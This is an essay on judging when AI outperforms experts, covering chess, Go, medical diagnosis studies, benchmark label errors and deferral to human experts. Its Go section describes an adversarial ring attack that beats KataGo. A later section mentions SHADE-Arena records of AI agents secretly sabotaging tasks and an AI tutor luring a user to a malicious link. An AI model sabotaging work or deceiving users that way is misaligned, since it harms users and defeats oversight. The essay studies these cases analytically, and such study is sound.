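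In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, gives an example of what a human partner used to add. One of his games reached a position from a 2014 opening book. The book recommended castling, and engines of the time also chose it, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. But the opponent could have held a draw in that endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards, looking further ahead than the engines could, played a rook move instead, reached a different endgame, and won.

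Edwards blames the change on engines that use neural networks, which he says transformed the game in about two years. The change seems to have been more gradual, since draws were already near 90% in the CCLA's figures before such engines became available. Edwards thinks people may still have an advantage in slow manoeuvring, where a plan can take dozens of moves. In the 32nd final he tried a plan with four steps. One step took 37 moves, and the next would have taken more than 50 without a capture or a pawn move, which would have made the game a draw under the rules. He gave up the plan, and the game ended in a draw anyway.

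Correspondence tournaments show that human judgement almost never changes the result any more, which is enough to make a human checker worth very little to someone who only wants to win. The draws do not establish that a human partner adds nothing, because they would also occur if people still improved the engines' moves by too little to turn a draw into a win. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, even a perfect partner could not win against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. The tournaments also have no engine-only entrants to compare with the players who use engines.

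A new scoring system may reveal smaller differences. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament that began in November 2025 and scores drawn games unequally when one side has the advantage. An engine playing alone under the same rules would be a useful comparison.

### A mistake that people could see

Go programs overtook the best human players later than chess engines did, and researchers then found a weakness that people could exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against fixed versions of KataGo. The adversary began with random play and faced stronger versions as training went on. It could find out how KataGo would respond to any position but could not see KataGo's internal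 settings.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a much more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

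This adversary won 97.3% of its games against an unprotected KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary was bad at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it by avoiding mistakes that KataGo made.

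People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several leading Go programs.

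A Go expert who overruled KataGo would make its play worse in most positions, but in these she could save the game if she recognised the ring and otherwise let KataGo play. KataGo's estimated chance of winning would not help her, because it typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring.

A program, not human experts checking KataGo's play, found the ring attack. It had trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Experts could understand the mistake once they saw it, but ordinary games gave them little reason to look for it.

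### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but researchers trained new ones that could beat it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) continued these tests on later versions.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
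|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the fix | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before the fix | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New version | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | New version | 65,536 | 56% |

After the fix, KataGo was harder to beat and successful attacks required more computing power to train, but KataGo still could not handle rings of stones in general. The newer attacks used rings of different shapes and sizes, all of which people can easily handle, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The table's rows can't be read as a steady trend, because the adversaries and the depth of search changed along with KataGo. They do show that passing a test based on a known failure did not protect KataGo against close variants of it.

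### Learning from stronger machines

If experts could learn what a stronger AI knows, they might be able to judge more of its answers. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such learning in more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To estimate how good each move was, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after that move with the chance after moves the program would have made.

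Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that did not appear in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

They say only that AI "may have" caused this, which is reasonable because the study compares periods, and anything else that changed in professional Go at the same time could have contributed. A player who memorised a program's usual moves would also score better, even without understanding them. Such a player might play the opening well but be unable to judge the program's moves in an unfamiliar position.

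Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four top grandmasters the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. The researchers developed a method for extracting concepts from the program, then chose positions to illustrate those that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. All four grandmasters worked on these positions and became better at solving them.

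This suggests that human experts can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge. But the study was small, its participants were exceptional players, and its method may have favoured concepts that people could learn. The grandmasters also practised seeing why AlphaZero was right, while a reviewer needs to notice when a system is wrong. The study did not test whether getting better at following a system's reasoning would help her do that or make her more willing to accept its mistakes.

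### What carries over to other fields

The attack on KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people overall and still make mistakes that people can see. Other systems may do the same, although Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. The attack also depended on an opponent who steered the game towards the weakness. Someone committing fraud might do this to a bank's AI, but a hospital's AI has no such opponent when it deals with a patient's illness.

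Experts may lose their value more slowly in other fields than they did in chess. A player and an engine have the same information about a position, whereas a physician may know things about a patient that the AI does not. But in other ways, correspondence players were much better placed than physicians to check an AI, because they could spend days on a decision, compare several engines, and eventually learn whether they had won.

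Mistakes are also unusually easy to study in games. Wang and colleagues could play more than 1,000 games against the same copy of KataGo, and Edwards could use new engines to find serious errors in games he had played decades earlier under the same rules. A hospital cannot treat the same patient twice to compare two decisions, and a researcher who chooses one line of work seldom learns what another would have produced. People in such fields can still deliberately search for an AI's failures, but someone has to be able to recognize them.

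The final score in Go showed that KataGo was wrong, even though it had been more than 99% confident. Without a score, the Go expert would have been one person objecting to a program that was nearly always right when the two disagreed. A radiologist who objects to a better AI's reading of a scan may be in that position, with no later test to show which of them was right.

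## How can AI be shown to beat experts when experts define the right answer?

Few professions have an objective measure of success like the final score of a game of Go, so researchers usually score an AI against labels that experts wrote. Experts sometimes get a label wrong, and the AI then loses marks if it gives the correct answer.

If expert labels on a set of yes/no cases are right 90% of the time, an AI that is right 97% of the time scores 87.6% against them, assuming its errors are independent of theirs. It agrees with a label when both are right (0.97 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.03 × 0.1). Under the same assumption, a second expert who is also right 90% of the time scores 82%. A system that copies the labellers, mistakes included, scores 100% but is right 90% of the time.

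In general, a system with accuracy A scores

AL + (1 − A)(1 − L)

against labels with accuracy L. With 90% accurate labels, a perfect system would score 90%. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points, so an AI that improved from 97% to 99% would see its score rise from 87.6% to 89.2%. The 97% AI disagrees with the labels in 124 cases and is right in 97 of them, which means that 78% of its apparent errors are really the labellers' errors.

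If an AI's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, the score at least ranks systems correctly. Otherwise, an AI that scores 87.6% against these labels could be right anywhere from 77.6% to 97.6% of the time, depending on how many of the labellers' 100 mistakes it repeats. An AI that is right only 90% of the time, the same as the second expert, would score 87.6% if it repeated 38 of those mistakes instead of the 10 expected by chance. This could easily happen, because developers often train an AI on labels from similar experts. An AI that scored 95% would have to repeat at least half of the mistakes.

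If an AI scores higher than an expert who didn't label the data, it is more accurate than that expert, provided it repeats no more of the labellers' mistakes than the expert does. If it repeats more of them, it can score higher while being less accurate.

### The emergency-room study

A widely reported claim that AI outperforms doctors comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, on five sets of written cases, then tested its successor, o1, on the records of real emergency patients.

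| Task | What counted as right | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | The published diagnosis | Listed it in 78.3% | Did worse on the 101 cases with a comparison |
| Written reasoning on 20 teaching cases | Two physicians' marks on a 10-point scale | Perfect in 78 of 80 answers | Perfect in 28 of 80 (attending physicians) |
| Management of 5 cases | A scoring guide agreed by 25 experts | 89% | 34% |
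| Diagnosis of 6 cases | A scoring guide applied by two physicians | 97% | 74% (the gap could be chance) |
| Estimating probabilities in 5 cases | An expert panel's figures from published research | About as good as GPT-4 | Much more varied |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | The final diagnosis in the patient's record | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

In most of the written tasks, graders marked new answers from the model and compared the marks with those physicians had received in earlier studies. The graders probably knew they were marking an AI's answers.

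The emergency experiment was more careful. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency room. The model and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text from each patient's record at three stages: on arrival, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission. At each stage they listed up to five possible diagnoses. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two other physicians who had co-written the study first read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded how close each list came to it. Software had reduced every list to plain disease names so that the writing style would not reveal the source.

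When the patients arrived, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 of the 76, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, the model did so for 62 and the physicians for 60 and 53, so its lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine patients to two.

The two graders gave a list exactly the same mark only 54% of the time, and they settled their differences by discussion. When asked who had written each list, one answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. The study concludes that blinding worked. But the first grader identified the source correctly 15.2% of the time. If that is a share of all lists, as it appears to be, this grader was right in more than nine out of ten guesses, so the blinding was not perfect. Still, the grader identified too few lists to explain the model's lead on arrival, unless the grader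 marked those lists very differently.

This reference standard has an advantage over ordinary expert labels because the graders knew what had later happened to the patient. That knowledge let them recognise a good diagnosis without being better diagnosticians than the model. The standard still depends on what the hospital's doctors eventually found, so a correct diagnosis that those doctors never made would have counted as wrong.

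It may also have underrated the physicians. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the study tested no emergency physicians. She adds that their first aim is to rule out whatever could kill the patient. An emergency physician who can list five diagnoses will include some that are unlikely but deadly, and will lose marks if the patient only has heartburn. Panthagani would rather compare how often doctors and AI miss deadly diagnoses. The study's closest measure covers 18 of the teaching cases, in which the model did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses than physicians did.

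In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing also notes that the study does not examine which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated in one group, such as the elderly. Gustavo Carneiro thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that the model had seen some of the published cases in training. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The emergency records were private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

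Adam Rodman, a senior author and one of the graders, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but does not show that using them improves care. That reading is fair and more modest than the preprint's title, which called the performance "superhuman".

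### When graders know whose answer it is

In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, Shahriar reviews a study in which the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health makes the AI, which questions patients before a virtual urgent-care visit and then suggests a diagnosis and treatment. Physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases, and the treating doctors' decisions in 79%. K Health sponsored the study, was involved in the grading and employed eight of the authors.

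Graders' knowledge of the source would explain the whole gap if it led them to mark down an extra 7 in every 100 of the doctors' decisions. The bias could also have gone the other way, since some physicians may be harder on a machine than on a colleague. The comparison also excluded the 21% of otherwise suitable visits in which the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, although doctors have to make decisions in such cases too.

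The graders also often disagreed with each other, which better blinding would not have solved. In 114 of the 199 cases where the AI and the doctor differed, the first two graders were at least two categories apart on a four-category scale, so a third had to join them. These were mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. Shahriar criticises the study for not reporting how often the three then agreed, or whether their discussions favoured the AI or the doctors.

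### Errors in the answer key

Experts also write the answer keys in mathematics and programming, where answers seem more objective. FrontierMath is a collection of math problems that can take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), its maintainers corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, or 42% in total. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58%.

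The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that AI helped with the review, though Epoch AI's account of the update does not describe how it found the errors. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed much the same. We would expect this if the models' mistakes were mostly unrelated to the errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, but when the same model scores higher on the corrected problems, the gain comes from the corrections.

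The audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, is better documented. Hidden tests decide whether a model has fixed each problem. Three developers had checked every problem before its release, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others tested for features that were not in the instructions.

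Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. Most of its failures may therefore reflect flaws in the problems rather than limits in its ability.

As with copying the labellers, a model can gain marks on programming problems by reproducing the original programmer's arbitrary choices, without being any better at programming. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. On one of them, its reasoning included the name of a required setting, recalled from the software's release notes.

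A model's failures showed the engineers where to look, but people found the flawed tests. OpenAI used another model only to investigate what the tested models had memorised. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which AI did more of the work. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those problems, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming that 200 were broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

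Audits that re-examine only the cases where a model disagrees with the labels miss the wrong labels that the model matches. In the 1,000-case example, experts who re-examined every disagreement with the 97% accurate AI could correct 97 of the 100 wrong labels. If the AI had repeated half of the labellers' mistakes, 50 wrong labels would remain, and the AI's answers would be scored as correct in all 50 cases.

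### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' first impressions by waiting to see what happens. Shahriar gives the example of coeliac disease, which a biopsy of the small intestine can confirm. A pathologist still has to read the biopsy, but it contains information that nobody had at the original diagnosis.

Biopsies are most useful when the doctors being compared with the AI do not decide who gets one. If only patients whom doctors suspect of having cancer get a biopsy, a cancer that only the AI noticed will count as a false alarm. Following every patient for long enough solves this problem, at least for diseases that eventually become obvious.

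Decisions that look better may also fail to improve outcomes. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics that gave clinicians a language model to support their decisions. Clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failure, the trial's main outcome, did not change. Ranji compares this with decades of hospital quality programmes, in which improving a measured process often did little for patients.

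The trial tested clinicians with AI help, so it does not show how the AI would have done alone. Its result also does not prove that the better plans were worthless. Outcomes are the most trustworthy standard, but they may not reveal a modest improvement in decisions, because many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician decides. If treatment fails in 5% of patients and better decisions would reduce that to 4.5%, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

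### Getting more out of expert opinion

When no outcome is available, researchers can combine the answers of several experts. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five experts, this rises to 99.1%. The gain is smaller if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

A panel can also re-examine cases where the AI's answer differs from the original label, which may reveal that the AI detected something the labeller missed. Panel members should record their own answers before they see the AI's, as the engineers did in the SWE-bench Pro audit, because they might otherwise adopt its mistakes. Dropping the disputed cases instead, as in the study of ear images, makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the cases where an AI could prove better than experts.

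A statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how accurate each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. It can start from the majority answer in each case, estimate how often each rater departs from it, give the more reliable raters more weight, and repeat until the estimates settle. With three raters and a yes/no question, a simpler calculation shows why this can work. If g₁ and g₂ are the AI's rates of agreement with two experts and g₁₂ is the experts' rate of agreement with each other, and if errors are independent and equally common for both answers, then

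(2A − 1)² = (2g₁ − 1)(2g₂ − 1) / (2g₁₂ − 1).

In the earlier example, the AI agrees with each expert 87.6% of the time and the experts agree with each other 82% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.752 × 0.752 / 0.64, or about 0.884, which gives A = 97%. The agreement rates alone are enough to calculate the AI's true accuracy and to show that it is better than either expert.

But suppose the experts share some of their mistakes, so that both are wrong in 5% of cases instead of 1%. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they now agree with each other in 90% of cases. The same formula then gives an accuracy of 92% for the AI and almost 95% for the experts. This reverses the true order, because the formula counts the experts' agreement as evidence that they are right. With only three raters, the agreement rates would not reveal the mistake. More raters can help, especially if some of them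 reach their answers in different ways.

Another option is to show experts two answers without saying who wrote them and ask which is better. But experts can only reward what they can follow. Suppose an AI and a physician disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 and the physician in 20. In 40 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, the expert judges cannot follow why, and they choose the right answer only 30% of the time. In the other 60 cases, they choose it 80% of the time. They will prefer the AI's answer in 48 of the 100 cases, which makes the AI look slightly worse than the physician.

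In some fields, part of the work doesn't need expert judgement. For example, a program can check a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, but Epoch AI notes that someone still has to state the problem correctly.

### Could superiority go unnoticed?

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that people will often fail to notice when AI becomes far better than the best experts. Experts can grade a system weaker than themselves, but once it overtakes them, its best answers may look like mistakes. Grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves in 1970, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Manheim imagines an AI that detects cancers no human can see on a scan. It would score worse than a weaker system, and he doubts that anyone would check whether those patients had developed cancer a year later.

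The evidence supports only part of this argument. In the 1,000-case example, the AI still scores higher than the second expert, although the labels make its lead look smaller. The graders in the emergency-room study could recognise better diagnoses because they had information from later in the patient's treatment. Manheim is too pessimistic about cancer, because researchers look for cancers that appear after a clear scan, as they did in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in mammography. In programming, people eventually found the flawed tests because of the models' failures, but SWE-bench Verified had been in use for about 18 months by then.

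Manheim is more convincing when he writes that a test can't show how much better AI is than people if both get perfect scores. Similarly, he writes, nobody knows how safe self-driving cars would be at higher speeds, because they have to obey the speed limit.

Medical treatment is the most convincing example of how expert judgment can keep an AI's advice from being tested. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe will harm the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could show whether the drug works, but ethics committees usually expect real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Researchers could begin with cases in which doctors consider both treatments acceptable. Good results there might make doctors more willing to test the AI's stranger recommendations.

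## Which cases should be sent to a human expert?

Even when an AI outperforms experts on average, experts may still do better on some cases. A hospital could let the AI decide most cases and pass the rest to a human, an arrangement known as *deferral*. The expert solves each deferred case herself, rather than judging the AI's answer as a reviewer would, and her answer is final. The hard part is choosing, before anyone knows the right answers, the cases where she will do better than the AI.

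### From low confidence to a comparison

The simplest method is to defer whenever the AI is unsure. This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites Chow's 1970 paper for its study of the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. Suppose abstaining is a fraction d as bad as making an error. If the AI's best answer has a probability p of being right, it has a probability 1 − p of being wrong, so the AI should abstain when 1 − p is greater than d. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the AI should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

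Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, whoever takes over the case. *Learning to defer* also considers how well that person is likely to do. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018), who wanted to make joint decisions by people and AI more accurate and fairer, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who worked out how to train the AI and its deferral rule together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the quantity to minimise as

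L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y)].

Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the AI's answer and m the expert's. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the AI keeps it, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true. L is therefore the share of cases in which whoever decided was wrong. To make it as small as possible, the system should defer when

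P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

which means that the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the AI's.

The table compares the two rules on three invented yes/no cases, with Chow's threshold set at 80%.

| Case | AI's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Who decides under Chow's rule | Who decides under learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear scan | 95% | 80% | AI | AI |
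| A blurred scan | 65% | 55% | Expert | AI |
| A shadow left by an operation the AI has no record of | 90% | 97% | AI | Expert |
| Average accuracy | 83.3% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 85.7% |

Both rules send the expert one case. Chow's rule sends her the blurred scan, which she is even more likely than the AI to get wrong, so the results are worse than if the AI had decided every case. Learning to defer sends her the case where she has relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. If her time is expensive, she should get a case only when she is clearly more likely than the AI to be right. When an error does $1,000 of harm and her reading costs $20, the difference needs to be at least two percentage points.

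In practice, the system must estimate these chances from past cases that include both the right answer and an expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the right answer in every case, and raises the score of "defer" whenever the expert was right. With enough data, the scores become proportional to the chances in the table. For the shadow, those chances are 90% and 10% for the AI's two answers and 97% for the expert. "Defer" therefore gets 49% of the total score and the AI's best answer gets 46%, so the case goes to the expert. If the "right answers" in the training data are expert opinions, the system will overrate experts who share the labellers' mistakes.

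### Deferral in screening

CoDoC (2023), short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, chooses between an AI's reading of a medical image and the clinic's usual procedure. According to *MPD²-Router* (2026), CoDoC showed that selective deferral can improve diagnostic accuracy and reduce workload in screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious arrangement, in which the AI never decided a case alone. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

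*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading for radiologists. That reduction implies that roughly one mammogram in eight went to two readers.

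In the latest results, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result, were 12% less common with AI support. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers designed this comparison to test whether AI support was no worse than standard screening. The panel thinks the extra cancers found with AI support reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, since some small cancers would never have caused harm.

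The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms got a second reader, because the software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. Having one reader instead of two on most mammograms is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the gain in detection probably came from the decision support, or from radiologists looking more carefully at mammograms with high scores.

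The MASAI score also measures the risk of cancer, which is different from the chance that a second radiologist would notice something the first missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version of the software with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Under the trial's rule, the newer version would have sent a second reader more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no more of those that screening had missed. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible, so no reader could have caught them.

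### When people are rarely better

Xu and colleagues also tested deferral on the tasks they used to compare GPT-5-mini with lay people (discussed earlier), where the AI was far ahead. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets on general knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding long texts and spotting deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five crowd workers also answered each question. They could search the web and use AI tools as long as they did not rely only on AI. Using AI tools may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

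The researchers left out one dataset because the AI was right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the deferral thresholds and tested them on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these. The majority of workers were right and the AI wrong on only another 8.9%, so even perfect deferral could have raised accuracy to no more than 77.8%.

The best real method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. Every method left at least 93% of the questions to the AI. The simplest, Chow's rule with a threshold for each group of tasks, did almost as well as the two that also used the workers' confidence. Those two would save little labour in practice, because people have to answer a question before they can say how sure they are.

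The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its errors on some tasks and useless on others. On one set of 191 questions, its confidence scored 0.81 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. On the three deception datasets, the score was about 0.50. One of these, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents that may be secretly sabotaging their work. The AI judged only 59.4% of these records correctly but remained highly confident.

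Knowing exactly where the AI errs would still not show where people do better. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. Most of these questions were hard for everyone, like the blurred scan. They also contained only about a quarter of the AI's errors, so an expert who received only these questions would never have seen the rest.

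The kind of task may be a better guide than confidence when deciding which cases to send to an expert. In one deception dataset, people noticed when an AI tutor was trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In a dataset of factual questions, the 12 questions that only people got right each needed a single simple search. Xu and colleagues found these patterns after seeing the results, and the patterns are based on few questions, so they need testing on new data.

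None of the participants were recruited as specialists, and some of the questions were graduate-level science problems. Chemists or physicists would surely have corrected more of the AI's errors on those problems, so the 8.9% is a poor estimate of what experts could add in their own fields. A deferral system would still have to pick the right cases to send them.

### Why AI help mostly repeated what the AI knew

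Xu and colleagues also tried to make people better at the questions the AI was unsure about. In one version, workers saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's.

| | Number of questions | People without help | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI was wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% (the gain could be chance) |

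About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had already answered correctly. A system that can use the AI's answer gains nothing when people get better at those questions.

When the AI was right, its suggestion gave people something to check, such as a detail they had missed in a long story. When it was wrong, the right answer was either ranked second or missing. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, and on tedious questions they used it as a shortcut. They adopted the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

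In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and left the rest to people. This seemed to help with questions that needed several separate searches, but it failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct it on that point.

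### What happens as the AI improves

People were right on about 29% of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong. If they were right on the same share of the errors made by a 95% accurate AI, they would be right where it was wrong in only 1.4% of all cases. With a 99% accurate AI, this share would fall to 0.3%. It would be lower still if the remaining errors were also harder for people.

Better models are not necessarily better at identifying which cases to send to an expert. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research showing that medical language models can be good at diagnosis but fail to abstain when they should. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), models' tendency to abstain is nearly unrelated to their accuracy, and they rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

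The system also needs up-to-date information about the expert. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method uses the expert's recent results to decide which cases to defer. It outperformed standard learning to defer on pictures of everyday objects, chest X-rays and hate speech, but all the experts were simulated.

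Mou and colleagues point out that the system can observe the expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends her. If it handles 100 cases a day and defers 1%, it gets one of her answers a day, and can use it to measure her accuracy only if someone later finds out whether she was right. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within five points would take about 250 answers, and the hospital may have replaced the AI by then. If the system's estimate of her accuracy is too low, it may also stop sending her cases and never get the data to correct the estimate. Sending her some routine cases at random would help, and would reveal some of the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

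Deferral does make errors more common in the cases people see. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was wrong 62% of the time, twice its overall error rate, so people had good reason to look carefully. But an expert who sees only unusual cases may do much worse than her past record suggests. Suppose she is right on 95% of ordinary scans and 60% of unusual ones, and one scan in ten is unusual. Her overall accuracy is 91.5%, but if all the deferred scans are unusual, her accuracy on them is only 60%. A system that used her overall accuracy to decide which scans to defer would send her far too many unusual ones.

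The independent tie-break method described earlier doesn't require predicting who will be right, but it does require a person to judge every case, which is the work that deferral is supposed to avoid.

### How people respond when the AI abstains

Learning to defer usually assumes that an expert answers a deferred case as she would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which needs its own drug. An AI predicted how likely each condition was. For one group of clinicians, it withheld its potentially harmful predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

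Nearly all of those potentially harmful predictions were wrong. In these cases, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained were more likely than clinicians without AI to leave a patient's condition untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

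Clinicians may have assumed the disease was absent when the AI gave no prediction, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it could be present or absent. In the notation above, the expert's answer m changed because the system had deferred. A deferral rule based on how she performs without AI will then overestimate what she adds. The AI also abstained more accurately than a real system could, because the researchers used the correct answers to hide every wrong prediction.

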